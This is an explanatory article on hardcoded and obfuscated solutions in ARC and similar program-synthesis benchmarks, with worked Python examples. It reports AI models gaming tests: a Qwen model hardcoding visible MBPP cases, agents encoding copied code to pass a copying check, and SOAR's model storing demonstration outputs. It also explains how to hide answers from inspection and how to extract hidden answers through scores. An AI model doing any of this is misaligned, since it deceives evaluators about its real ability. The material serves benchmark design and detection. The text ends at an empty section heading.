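# Hardcoded and obfuscated solutions on ARC and other program-synthesis benchmarks

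## What do ARC and similar benchmarks ask a program to do?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification, often a short list of example inputs and their expected outputs. Several benchmarks use such lists to measure how well a person or an AI system can work out a rule from a few cases. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles on coloured grids, is a prominent one. A program can also match the examples without containing the rule, by storing the expected outputs and returning them, which programmers call hardcoding. A benchmark score that counts hardcoded programs overstates the ability it is meant to measure.

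### Programs from examples

Many people who cannot write a program can show what it should do. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes a spreadsheet user who knows how a column of names should look but cannot write the code to reformat it. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers a program from a few cells the user has finished and fills in the rest.

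The examples in a task are input-output pairs (i₁, o₁), …, (iₖ, oₖ). *Narcissus* (2026), a paper on search methods for synthesis, sets out the usual criterion that a program p solves the task if p(iⱼ) = oⱼ for every j. Checking a candidate takes only k runs, but finding a solution takes a lot of computation because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their size.

This criterion covers only the listed inputs, but *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) describes the goal as a program that generalises to unseen inputs. The paper notes that most work in the field assumes there are enough examples to determine a single program. When there aren't, a program can meet the criterion and still fail on unseen inputs.

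Some benchmarks therefore test programs on more than the initial examples. *CodeARC* (2025), by Wei, Suresh and colleagues, gives a language model ten input-output examples of a hidden Python function, which the model has to reconstruct. The model may request outputs for further inputs of its choice, up to a total of 30 examples in the main experiment. Two automatic testing tools then search for an input on which the reconstruction and the original give different outputs. This check is approximate, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they agree on all inputs.

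### The ARC format

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced ARC in 2019. *On the Measure of Intelligence* called it "perhaps best understood as a program synthesis benchmark". Each ARC puzzle, or task, has a few demonstration pairs, which show an input grid with its correct output grid. It also has one or more test inputs, for which the solver must produce the output grids. Within a task, the same unstated rule determines every output from its input, and each task has its own rule.

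A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells. Each cell holds one of ten values, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9 and viewers display as colours. Most grids are much smaller. In the original collection, the median height was 9 cells and the median width was 10. According to ARC Prize's *Official Guide* for entrants to the benchmark's yearly competition, a task has two to ten demonstration pairs, typically three, and one to three test inputs, typically one.

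The solver must choose the output grid's height and width and the value of every cell. It has two attempts per test input (Chollet's first version allowed three), and an attempt counts only if the whole grid is correct. Under the original rules, a task with two test inputs counted as solved only if both outputs were correct. The guide's scoring gives half credit for getting one of the two right.

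The tasks draw on what Chollet calls Core Knowledge, which children acquire early and which includes the notion of an object, counting and simple geometry. They require no language and no facts about the world. Chollet assumed that neither the solver nor its developers would know the evaluation tasks in advance.

### One task, two programs

Here is a made-up task with two demonstration pairs, smaller and easier than most real ones.

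```
Pair 1       1 0 0      0 0 1
             0 2 0  ->  0 2 0
             0 0 3      3 0 0

Pair 2       4 4 0      0 4 4
             0 0 0  ->  0 0 0
             5 0 0      0 0 5

Test input   0 6 7
             0 0 6  ->  ?
             8 0 0
```

The intended rule is to mirror the grid from left to right. A Python program can carry it out in one line, by reversing each row:

```python
def mirror(grid):
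    return [row[::-1] for row in grid]
```

A second program, without mirroring anything, compares the input with the two example inputs shown in the task and returns the output for the one that matches. If neither matches, it returns the input unchanged.

```python
def lookup(grid):
    if grid == [[1,0,0], [0,2,0], [0,0,3]]:
        return [[0,0,1], [0,2,0], [3,0,0]]
    if grid == [[4,4,0], [0,0,0], [5,0,0]]:
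        return [[0,4,4], [0,0,0], [0,0,5]]
    return grid
```

Both programs pass both demonstration pairs. On the test input, `mirror` produces the correct rows 7 6 0, 6 0 0 and 0 0 8, while `lookup` returns the input unchanged, which is wrong. With ten colours, there are one billion possible 3 by 3 grids. `lookup` gives the right output for 1,000,002 of them (0.1%), namely the two it has stored and the million that are their own mirror image.

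### Why the examples cannot separate them

The first pair fits both a mirror and a quarter turn clockwise, since both produce the same output from that input. The second pair excludes the quarter turn, which would put 5 0 4 in the top row. More pairs would exclude more rules, but no finite number would exclude every alternative to the mirror. A program could apply `mirror` to every grid except one that the task does not show, and return something else for that grid. It would still pass every pair, and there are 999,999,998 such grids at this size alone. Chan and Cotterell state the general result that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many programs whose outputs diverge on unseen inputs.

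They treat the choice among these programs as a problem of probability. Let p⁰(f) be the plausibility of a program f before any examples, and D the set of examples. Each example multiplies the plausibility of f by 1 if f reproduces it and by 0 if f does not, after which the values are rescaled to sum to one. `mirror` and `lookup` reproduce both pairs, so each keeps a factor of 1, and

p(mirror | D) / p(lookup | D) = p⁰(mirror) / p⁰(lookup).

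The examples don't change the relative probability of the two programs. Any reason to prefer `mirror` has to come from a prior view about which programs are plausible, or from a new input on which the two give different outputs.

One way to build in such a view is to restrict the language. Many ARC solvers search over programs built from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small library of operations such as rotating, cropping or recolouring. If the library has no operation for writing out an arbitrary grid, the search cannot produce `lookup`, but it may also miss some genuine rules. Solvers in which a language model writes Python can express any ARC rule, but they can express a table of answers just as easily.

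Some programs fit all the demonstration pairs without solving the task. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write Python programs for ARC tasks and kept the programs that reproduced all the demonstration pairs. About 9% of those programs gave a wrong output for the test input. A majority vote among the kept programs would have removed roughly half of these errors. A program can fail this way by computing a wrong rule as well as by storing answers, so the 9% is not a rate of hardcoding.

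### Induction and transduction

ARC scores output grids, so a solver need not write a program. It can use induction, which means inferring a rule from the demonstration pairs, usually as a program, and then applying it to the test input. For example, a person might write "reverse each row" and follow that instruction. A solver can also use transduction, which means predicting the output grid directly from the pairs and the test input without stating a rule, as a neural network does when it emits the nine digits of the answer.

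In induction, a solver can run an inferred program on the demonstration pairs and discard it if it fails. It can't check a directly predicted grid this way, but transduction always supplies an answer, while induction may find no program. Li and colleagues trained the same type of network both ways on the same tasks and found that the two versions solved largely different puzzles. On the 400 public evaluation tasks, their strongest systems solved 38% by induction and 43% by transduction. They reached 56.75% by trying induction first and using transduction when no program fitted the pairs.

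A language model may predict the output grid directly and then write a program that only prints it. The submission looks like induction, but the program contains no rule and would print the same grid for any input.

### Three sets and three versions

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, divides the tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks, including the correct outputs for their test inputs. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but to test commercial models on them, the foundation has to send them to the companies' servers. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2024* that this creates a risk of leakage. The private tasks stay hidden from almost everyone. In the competitions on the first two versions, entrants' programs run on these tasks offline.

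| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training, 400 evaluation | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training, 120 evaluation | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 environments | 55 | 55 |

ARC Prize's guide lists 1,000 training tasks for ARC-AGI-2, but *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives 400, all carried over from ARC-AGI-1.

Repeated scoring leaks information about a private test set. The same 100 private tasks were used in four competitions between 2020 and 2024, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them. Entrants can learn a little about the hidden tasks from each score, because a change to the program that raises the score must have helped with some of them. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers moved the running leaderboard to the semi-private set and scored entries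 on the private set only once, after the competition closed.

Most tasks in ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 collection, depend on a single transformation. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the grid format but combines several interacting rules or steps in one task. ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the input-output pairs with interactive environments on a 64 by 64 grid. The solver receives no instructions and has to discover the goal by acting.

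### Hardcoding, obfuscation and contamination

A hardcoded solution, such as `lookup`, is a program that returns stored answers for particular inputs instead of computing them from a rule. The definition applies whether a person or a model wrote the program, and whatever the motive. In ARC-AGI-3, the stored answers are moves instead of grids. The foundation released software that scores 100% on all 25 public environments by replaying recorded human play, to show that scores on those environments do not measure progress.

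An obfuscated solution is a hardcoded solution whose stored answers are encoded or compressed, so that they cannot be read in the source. For example, the first output in the mirror task, written row by row, is 001020300. A program could store it as the hexadecimal number F918C and convert it back when it runs. Programmers may do this to shorten the code rather than to hide the answers. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) shows ARC programs with outputs packed into large integers and compressed strings, in connection with a contest for the shortest code.

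Contamination differs from hardcoding in that a model memorises answers during training, so they are stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than in program text. The evidence for it is usually indirect. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or any colours. The model's written reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC's viewers use. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but said they could not measure how far this raised its score. The observation shows that the model was familiar with ARC material, but because the colour scheme is public, it doesn't show that the model had memorised the answer to any private task.

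Contamination can lead to hardcoding, as when a model recalls an output grid and writes it into a program. But a model whose training data included the mirror task may instead recall `row[::-1]`, which handles every new grid correctly. Neither reading that program nor testing it on new inputs will show that the model never inferred the rule from the two pairs.

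## How can answers be stored and disguised in a program?

A hardcoded program has one part that recognises the input and another that stores the answers. In `lookup`, the two comparisons recognise the input, and the nested lists after `return` store the answers. A programmer can change either part without changing the other.

### Recognising the input

`lookup` uses exact match, so it contains a full copy of each input it can answer. Language models also write such code. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) gives an example from a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, which was given an exercise from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. The model wrote an if-else chain with two branches. The first returns `('WEB', 'is', 'best')` if the list is `["WEB", "is"]`, and the second returns a stored tuple for one other list. Judging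 by these two cases, the function should append a string to a list and return the result as a tuple.

This code ignores its second argument and returns nothing for any other list. It passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. The single expression `tuple(lst + [string])` would implement the apparent rule, but the model's written reasoning was that it had only two cases to handle.

A program can store a hash of each input instead of the whole input. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and the same data always give the same value. For example, a program could treat the nine cells of a 3 by 3 grid as one number and take the remainder after division by 997. The two example inputs of the mirror task, 100020003 and 440000500, leave remainders of 963 and 472.

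```python
def hashed(grid):
    n = int("".join(str(c) for row in grid for c in row))
    answers = {963: [[0,0,1], [0,2,0], [3,0,0]],
               472: [[0,4,4], [0,0,0], [0,0,5]]}
    return answers.get(n % 997, grid)
```

Different inputs can share a hash. About two million of the billion possible 3 by 3 grids leave one of these two remainders, and `hashed` returns a stored answer for all of them. Accidental matches are rarer with a longer hash and practically never happen with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash of 64 hexadecimal digits. SHA-256 also hides the inputs, since the only known way to recover a grid from its hash is to try candidate grids until one matches.

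A fingerprint is a property of the input that a program uses to choose a stored answer. If a task's inputs differ in size, their height or width may be enough. Both example inputs in the mirror task are 3 by 3, but their top-left cells differ:

```python
def corner(grid):
    if grid[0][0] == 1:
        return [[0,0,1], [0,2,0], [3,0,0]]
    return [[0,4,4], [0,0,0], [0,0,5]]
```

`corner` passes both demonstration pairs, but it can return only two grids. It is right for exactly two of the billion possible 3 by 3 inputs. The test input has 0 in its top-left cell, so `corner` returns the second stored grid, which is wrong.

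A program that always returns the same answer can earn credit without recognizing its input if that answer is common. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents keep extending their own code, includes a task on web page layout. The value `display: block` is correct for most page elements, so a program could get many values right by always printing it. The benchmark's grader therefore gives credit for an element only if all of its layout values are correct. ARC's all-or-nothing scoring of grids has a similar effect.

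### Storing the output

The simplest ways to store answers are an if-else chain, with one answer in each branch, and a lookup table, such as a Python dictionary. `corner` uses a chain and `hashed` uses a table. A reader can see the output grids in both.

For each of three ARC tasks, Moffitt presents a near-minimal program alongside a hardcoded one. The hardcoded programs store their outputs indirectly, in large integers, sparse lists and compressed strings. Moffitt adds that there is no limit to the ways the grids can be represented.

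F918C, the integer form of the first mirror output, does not record the two leading zeros of 001020300, so a program that uses it needs the size of the grid to put them back. Here is `corner` with both answers stored as integers:

```python
def packed(grid):
    n = 0xF918C if grid[0][0] == 1 else 0x29F6305
    s = str(n).zfill(9)
    return [[int(c) for c in s[i:i+3]] for i in (0, 3, 6)]
```

The second line of the function restores the nine digits, and the last line cuts them into three rows.

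A sparse list records only the cells that differ from the background. With rows and columns counted from zero, the first mirror output is

```python
[(0,2,1), (1,1,2), (2,0,3)]
```

where each triple gives a row, a column and a colour. This saves nothing here, because it takes nine numbers to describe nine cells. A 10 by 10 grid takes 100 digits in full and three digits per coloured cell as a sparse list. The sparse list therefore uses fewer digits if at most 33 cells are coloured.

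To store a grid as a compressed string, the programmer passes its text through a general-purpose compressor such as Python's zlib library. Shibata (2025), a competitor in a contest for short ARC programs, explains that zlib's format, Deflate, represents text as single characters and instructions to copy earlier stretches. For example, the grid row 0500500500 can become the characters 0, 5 and 0, followed by an instruction to go back three places and copy seven characters. Only three characters exist when the copying starts, so the rest are copied from characters the same instruction has just written.

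Ordinary code can remove repetition in the same way. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) consider how to write a short program that prints the whole ARC collection. A first version would store every puzzle in one giant string, and loops could then replace the repeated parts. A loop that prints the same row ten times is still a stored answer if its result doesn't depend on the input grid, even though it may look like a calculation.

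A program can also store answers in the weights of a neural network. In Liao and Gu's proposed scheme, the program contains a long list of weights for a small network fitted to one puzzle at a time. Running the network recreates that puzzle's grids, but no weight corresponds to a particular cell.

### The size of a stored grid

These forms differ a good deal in length. The table shows the space each takes to store one 10 by 10 grid of randomly coloured cells, excluding the decoding code.

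| Form | Size |
|---|---|
| Nested Python list, without spaces | 221 characters |
| Decimal digits | 100 characters |
| Hexadecimal digits | at most 84 characters |
| Base-64 text | 56 characters |
| Information limit | about 332 bits (42 bytes) |

Each row of the nested list has ten digits, nine commas and two brackets, or 21 characters. With the commas between rows and the outer brackets, the ten rows take 221 characters. The digit string leaves out the punctuation, which makes up more than half of these (121).

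The limit comes from counting the possible grids. With ten colours and 100 cells there are 10¹⁰⁰ of them, and n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ. Setting 2ⁿ equal to 10¹⁰⁰ gives

n = 100 × log₂ 10 ≈ 332.

If all the grids are equally likely, no encoding can be appreciably shorter than this limit on average. A hexadecimal digit takes one byte of source text but carries only four bits, so the hexadecimal form is about twice as long as the limit. Base-64, a common way to write binary data as text, carries six bits per character.

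ARC grids have regularities that let a program store them in fewer bits. If a 10 by 10 grid has only two colours, it takes one bit per cell, or 100 bits, plus a few more to name the colours. If the left half mirrors the right, the program can store just 50 cells, in about 166 bits. A grid that is blank except for four coloured cells needs only about 35 bits, since there are 3.9 million ways to place the four cells and 6,561 ways to colour them.

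A general-purpose compressor may not get near these figures on a single grid. In the compressed contest programs that Shibata describes, the Deflate data begin with a header of 30 to 50 bytes, which mainly records the code used for the rest. That header is about as large as an entire packed random grid. Deflate also has a fixed code that needs no such header, but it uses eight bits for every digit it does not copy. Compression therefore works best on a grid with a lot of repetition, or on several grids together.

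### What encoding changes

`corner` and `packed` return the same output for every input, so any new grid that exposes one also exposes the other. Their source code differs, so a search for `[0,0,1]` finds the first answer in `corner` but misses it in `packed`.

Encoding the answers can therefore get a program past a check of its text, but not past a check of what it does. *Multi-step SWE* uses the latter. Some of its tasks come with public test suites, whose expected outputs an agent could hardcode. The graders add modified versions of these tests, such as blockchain test cases with changed account balances, whose outputs the agent has never seen. A program that contains only the public answers fails the modified tests, however it stores those answers.

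Encoded answers can still be recovered. The program has to output them when it runs, so it must contain or import whatever it needs to decode them. For example, running `print(0xF918C)` in Python gives 1020300. The inputs may not be recoverable, because the program only has to recognise them and can store a one-way hash of each instead.

A programmer can hide an answer better by making the decoding depend on the input. In the first mirror pair, if each grid is read as a number, the output is 98,999,703 less than the input. A program could store that difference and subtract it from the input, so neither grid would appear in its source. To see the answer, someone with the source would also need the puzzle, so that they could run the program on the example input.

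### Concealment and brevity

People encode answers either to hide them or to save space. According to Vice's *Kaggle Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, a team called BestPetting obtained the test data for a pet adoption contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, and hid it in its program in encoded form. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, discovered this nine months after the contest closed, while helping the pet adoption website PetFinder.my use the winning entries. The site's founder, Andy Koh, wrote that the program used only some of the encoded answers, to keep the score "realistic".

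Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that some AI agents, asked to rebuild a program from scratch, copied the original and encoded the copy to get it past a check for copying. BestPetting also used encoding to defeat inspection, but to hide a list of answers rather than a whole program.

In code golf, a contest to write the shortest program that passes the tests, entrants usually store or disguise answers to shorten their programs. The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship used the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. A correct program scored 2,500 points minus its length in bytes, with a minimum of one point (Kohei, Jokrasa and THUNDER THUNDER, 2025, *Parallel Sampling & Rule-based Prompt Generation for Code Golf*).

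Contestants therefore compressed entire programs. The submitted file held a compressed string and a short command to unpack and run it. Kohei and colleagues, who came fourth, told their language model to write repetitive code with consistent variable names, because such code compresses well. Shibata's team automatically renamed variables for the same reason. In one example, this reduced the compressed program from 225 bytes to 221. Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change the program's output. *ARC Golf*, a collection of contest tools from another entrant, Sakana AI, has one command to compress solutions and another to restore them.

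Even without compression, a golfed program can be hard to read. In the first task of the contest, the input is a 3 by 3 pattern in one colour and the output is a 9 by 9 grid. Each coloured cell of the input becomes a copy of the whole pattern, and each blank cell becomes a blank block. *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (Mao, 2025) quotes a 58-byte solution. Its core is the expression `[*g,min,p][2](r,s)`, which chooses the function to call by its position in a list.

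The program implements the task's rule and contains no stored grid. When it receives a grid, it calls itself on every pair of rows. When it receives two rows, it takes the smaller of each pair of cells, so the result is coloured only where both cells are coloured, as the rule requires.

The mirror rule can be made to look just as suspicious:

```python
exec(bytes.fromhex('703d6c616d62646120673a5b725b3a3a'
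                   '2d315d666f72207220696e20675d'))
```

The string is the hexadecimal form of `p=lambda g:[r[::-1]for r in g]`, which reverses each row of any grid. It is no easier to read than the integers in `packed`, but it encodes the rule, not the answers. An unreadable program is therefore not proof of hardcoding, and a reviewer has to decode a long encoded string before judging what the program does.

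### Partial hardcoding

A program can also combine a real computation with stored answers. Programmers may add such exceptions when their rule fits most of the examples but not all of them. In the mirror task, a program can combine the quarter turn, which fits only the first pair, with a stored answer for the second:

```python
def patched(grid):
    if grid[0][0] == 4:
        return [[0,4,4], [0,0,0], [0,0,5]]
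    return [list(r) for r in zip(*grid[::-1])]
```

`patched` passes both pairs. Its last line rotates grids of any size, so the program does not look like a table of answers. But its rule is wrong, and on the test input it returns the incorrect rows 8 0 0, 0 0 6 and 0 6 7. It is right for 900,001 of the billion possible 3 by 3 grids, and nearly all of those 900,001 look the same whether rotated or mirrored.

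The part of the program that computes answers can also be correct. If `mirror` had one stored exception, it would still handle almost every new grid correctly, and testing it on a few new grids would probably not reveal the exception. How much a stored answer matters depends on how much of the program's success it accounts for. BestPetting's contest entry would have been hard to judge by its score alone, because the team used the stored answers for only part of the test data.

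In Liao and Gu's scheme, the program for each puzzle stores a network's weights separately from the data that correct the network's output to match every known grid exactly. The less of the pattern the network captures, the more of the puzzle the program has to store as corrections. The unknown test output has no correction data, so the network has to predict it.

A program can use numbers taken from the examples without storing answers. Mao describes two ARC tasks in which lines extend from two coloured dots until they meet, with different colours and directions in each task. The team's programs for them are almost identical apart from the colour numbers. Those numbers come from the demonstration pairs, but the programs use them to draw lines on whatever grid they receive. A table of answers can also be legitimate if it covers every possible input, such as a table with ten correct entries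 for a function that accepts only the ten digits.

*EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark for reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. It uses a language model to review solutions, and the model's instructions classify stored outputs for known test inputs as hacking. But the instructions also list "detecting specific test patterns and returning pre-computed answers" among the shortcuts that may be legitimate, so a reviewer following them could classify a program like `corner` as either hacking or legitimate.

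Researchers also use the word "hardcoding" more loosely, for programs that copy part of a test without storing an answer. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave language models programming tasks with some or all of the tests in the prompt. One task required an error when the data on countries were missing. A model called OpenCoder wrote a correct program when it saw only some of the tests. When it saw all of them, its program replaced missing data with an empty collection, so the error never occurred and the program failed. One of the tests contained the same empty collection. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that it had leaked into the code, and they call this "test hard coding".

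Some programs fail on new grids even though they store nothing from the tests. Mao's team gave its language model existing ARC solutions written in a DSL, and found that some relied on shortcuts that worked on the original grids but not on a wider range of examples. Such a program computes its output from the input, but its rule is too narrow. Its failure on a new grid can look the same as that of `patched`, and telling them apart requires reading the source.

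## When does a hardcoded program raise a score?

A stored answer earns credit only if it is correct and the program later receives the matching input. The person or automatic search that writes the program must therefore obtain the correct output before the test. This can take a few seconds or be impossible, depending on which inputs the benchmark scores.

### Shown examples

If a benchmark scores programs on the same examples it shows, a programmer can copy every answer from the task, and `lookup` earns the same full marks as `mirror`. Moffitt had run similar contests before the Google Code Golf Championship and expected many entrants to submit hardcoded programs. Moffitt thought such programs would be hard to discourage if the organisers checked entries only on the original ARC examples.

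ARC gives no credit for the demonstration pairs. A score on them would be too high even for a solver that never hardcodes answers. *MADIL* (2025), a synthesis method that favours short descriptions, found a candidate rule that fits every demonstration pair for about 70 of ARC's evaluation tasks. For 57 of these (82%), the rule also gave the correct test outputs. Scoring on demonstration pairs would have credited the method with about a dozen tasks it had not solved.

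### Published test answers

A program that stored the published output for each test input in a table would score 100% on ARC's public evaluation set without solving any task, much as the replay software does on ARC-AGI-3. Chollet and colleagues report record scores only on the semi-private and private sets to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination.

A contest can also mix published and hidden cases. The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge 2026, which is unrelated to the ARC puzzles, ran each first-phase entry on 50 public and 50 private neural networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner reported that one entry used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. A program that treats the public cases specially would behave this way, although we can't tell from the pattern what it did with them. The organisers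 replied that the private networks let them check how closely the public and private results agree.

### Hidden answers to known inputs

In ARC's usual setting, the solver receives the test input but not the output. It can predict the output and store the prediction in a program, but submitting the predicted grid directly would score the same. To store an answer it could not have predicted, it needs another source of information, which can be the score itself.

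ARC's all-or-nothing scoring makes it slow to work out hidden answers from scores. A random guess at a 3 by 3 grid has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, and a guess with one wrong cell scores the same as a blank grid. Scores are more useful when an entrant already has a few candidates. An entrant with six candidate grids for one test input and two attempts per submission can find out which pair contains the right one within three submissions.

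Each score can also reveal only a limited amount of information. If each of 100 tasks counts as solved or not, the total has 101 possible values, so one score carries at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. A random 10 by 10 grid contains about 332 bits, so conveying one takes at least 50 scores. The roughly 10,000 scores that entrants received on ARC's private tasks could in principle have conveyed 200 such grids. But those scores went to many teams, and a score carries the full 6.7 bits only if all 101 totals were equally likely beforehand.

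Entrants can also fit a program to the hidden tasks without recovering whole grids, by keeping only the changes that raise the score. In a discussion of contest design, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes Blum and Hardt's finding that repeated scoring allows this kind of overfitting. Kaggle and the ARC-AGI-2 organisers guard against it by using separate data for the running and final scores.

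Hidden answers can be extracted much faster if the program can already compute them. In spring 2025, the programming site CodinGame ran a contest that ranked correct programs by their running time on hidden tests, called validators. Each test started from a 3 by 3 board of dice, and the program had to work through all the positions that could arise within a given number of turns. A program that prints a stored answer skips this work and takes almost no time. In the forum thread CodinGame's *Spring Challenge 2025*, one contestant described how to extract the answers. The program solves the test and then deliberately fails if a chosen bit of the answer is 1, so each submission reveals one bit and about 30 submissions reveal the whole answer.

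skotz (2025), in *CodinGame Spring Challenge 2025*, found a more direct way. The site displayed the number of distinct positions for each validator. Each of the nine cells is either empty or holds a die showing one to six, so there are only 7⁹ boards, or about 40 million. That was few enough for skotz to compute a table that lists, for any displayed number, the starting boards and depths that produce it.

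skotz finished 14th of 2,865 contestants. Most of the work was genuine: better algorithms and a faster programming language had cut the running time from 6,000 milliseconds to about 100. In the last few hours, skotz also hardcoded all the known validators, in case the final tests turned out to be slight modifications of them. Contestants on the forum expected the final tests to be different, but disagreed about whether the validators would still count towards the final rank.

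Given that uncertainty, hardcoding carried little risk. A program can look up its input in a table and run the real solver if it finds no match, and the lookup takes almost no time. We therefore can't tell from the 14th place whether the stored answers helped. If they did, they made a correct program look faster, whereas in ARC they would make a failing program look correct.

skotz suggested changing the validators with every submission, or using so many that their answers would not fit within the limit of 100,000 characters per program. Both have costs. Changing tests would let contestants resubmit until they drew an easy set, and a large number of tests would overload the site's servers.

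### Unseen tasks

For an unseen task, the author has no answers to store. An output copied from some other task will almost never be right.

A genuine program doesn't carry over to a new task either. Both `mirror` and `lookup` would fail a task about counting objects. The solver's ability to find another program does carry over, and a score on unseen tasks measures that ability. A solver that inferred the mirror rule from two pairs has some chance of inferring the counting rule, while a solver that only retrieved a stored answer has no stored answer for the new task.

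If a language model correctly predicts the output of an unseen task and writes that output into a program, the program is hardcoded. Its success doesn't inflate the score, though, because the model can make such predictions for other unseen tasks.

### The size of the inflation

Suppose a solver truly solves a share g of the tasks in a benchmark and has correct stored answers for a share h of the rest. The rest is 1 − g of all tasks, so the stored answers add (1 − g)h, and the measured score is

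m = g + (1 − g)h.

On equally hard unseen tasks, h is zero and the score is g. The inflation is therefore (1 − g)h.

With g = 0.20 and h = 0.50, the solver truly solves 20 tasks on a benchmark of 100 and has stored answers for 40 of the other 80, so its measured score is 0.60. On equally hard unseen tasks it would score 0.20, so two thirds of the measured score is inflation.

The value of h depends on access to the answers. If all the test answers are public, h can reach 1, and then m = 1 whatever g is. If half of the unsolved tasks have published answers and the others are secure, h can't exceed 0.50.

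A measured score doesn't determine g without some knowledge of h. Solving the formula for g gives

g = (m − h) / (1 − h),

so a measured score of 0.60 is compatible with any of these cases:

| Share of unsolved tasks with stored answers (h) | Share truly solved (g) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0 |

Stored answers can also reverse a ranking. A solver that truly solves half of the tasks and stores no answers scores 0.50. It ranks below the solver that scored 0.60, although that solver truly solves only a fifth of the tasks.

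The number of hardcoded programs can overstate the inflation in a score. Suppose the solver with g = 0.20 stores answers for 50 of the 100 tasks, chosen at random. On average, it could have solved 10 of those 50 anyway, so the inflation is 40 points. The count also includes programs whose stored answers earn no credit, such as `lookup` on ARC's test input.

The formula holds only if the unseen tasks are equally hard, and ARC's sets don't always match in difficulty. According to Chollet and colleagues, the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 have generally proved easier than the private ones. A solver with no stored answers would therefore also score lower on the private set.

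### Hardcoded programs inside a solver

When the test answers are hidden, a program that stores the demonstration outputs can't raise an ARC score, but it can lower one. Many solvers generate a large number of programs and use the demonstration pairs to choose among them. A program that stores the demonstration outputs matches every pair, so it may be chosen over a better one.

In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) found programs of this kind in the output of SOAR, their ARC solver. For each task, SOAR has a language model write 3,000 Python programs and runs them on the demonstration pairs. The model then makes 3,000 attempts to repair programs that got some pairs wrong, using the faulty program, its outputs and the correct outputs.

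SOAR also runs the programs on the test input and chooses two output grids to submit by vote. It then trains the model on selected programs and repeats the search with the improved model. With votes pooled across five open models, it solved 52% of the 400 public evaluation tasks.

In Appendix F, Pourcel and colleagues print a program that identifies inputs by their grid size. It first finds a coloured cell and saves its colour as `central_value`, but uses this only to check whether the grid is blank. If the grid is 13 by 13, 17 by 12, 13 by 18 or 17 by 19, the program returns a grid stored for that size. It returns any other input unchanged. The model copied the stored grids from outputs in its prompt.

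The repair step can encourage such copying. When a program fails on one pair, the model can look for a better rule or add an exception that returns the correct grid, as in `patched`. Both changes improve the score on the demonstration pairs equally.

### The vote

SOAR groups the programs by the grid they return for the test input. Each group gets a weight, and SOAR submits the grids of the two groups with the highest weights. Pourcel and colleagues give two different formulas for the weight. In the main text, it is the sum of the programs' accuracies, where a program's accuracy is the share of demonstration pairs it gets right. The main text refers to an appendix for details, but the formula there is

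weight = count + 1000 × mean accuracy,

where the count is the number of programs in the group.

In a made-up task with five demonstration pairs, three hardcoded programs reproduce all five pairs and give the same wrong test output. Forty other programs apply a rule that fits only three of the pairs but gives the right test output.

| Group | Programs | Mean accuracy | Weight in the appendix | Weight in the main text |
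|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded, wrong output | 3 | 1.0 | 1,003 | 3 |
| Imperfect rule, right output | 40 | 0.6 | 640 | 24 |

Under the appendix formula, the three hardcoded programs win, and the group of forty would need at least 404 members to overtake them. A single hardcoded program, with a weight of 1,001, would also beat the forty. Under the main-text formula, the forty win by 24 to 3. How vulnerable SOAR's vote was to a few hardcoded programs therefore depends on which formula the team used.

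SOAR still gets credit in this example because it submits the right grid as its second attempt. It loses the task only if two wrong groups rank above the right one. For example, three hardcoded programs could return the test input unchanged, while two others, which use a different fingerprint, return a copied demonstration output. Under the appendix formula, these two groups would have weights of 1,003 and 1,002, and the right grid would drop to third.

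Programs that follow different wrong rules tend to return different grids, which splits their votes. Hardcoded programs have fewer possible outputs. Those that return an unrecognised input unchanged all give the same output for it, however they check for their hardcoded inputs.

Pourcel and colleagues warn that hardcoded programs can "severely compromise" the vote. Appendix F doesn't measure the damage, but their main results set an upper limit on it. With all five models, at least one program gave the correct output for 57.25% of the evaluation tasks, while the vote solved 52%. A perfect choice among the same programs would have solved 21 more tasks (5.25 percentage points), so hardcoded programs can't have lowered the final vote's score by more than that. Wrong rules probably account for part of the gap.

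This ceiling doesn't include the harm that hardcoded programs can do to the search. To save computation, SOAR stops writing programs for a task once 100 of them fit all the demonstration pairs, and it applies the same limit separately to repairs. Hardcoded programs count towards the 100, so the search may stop before the model has written a program with the right rule.

### The training data

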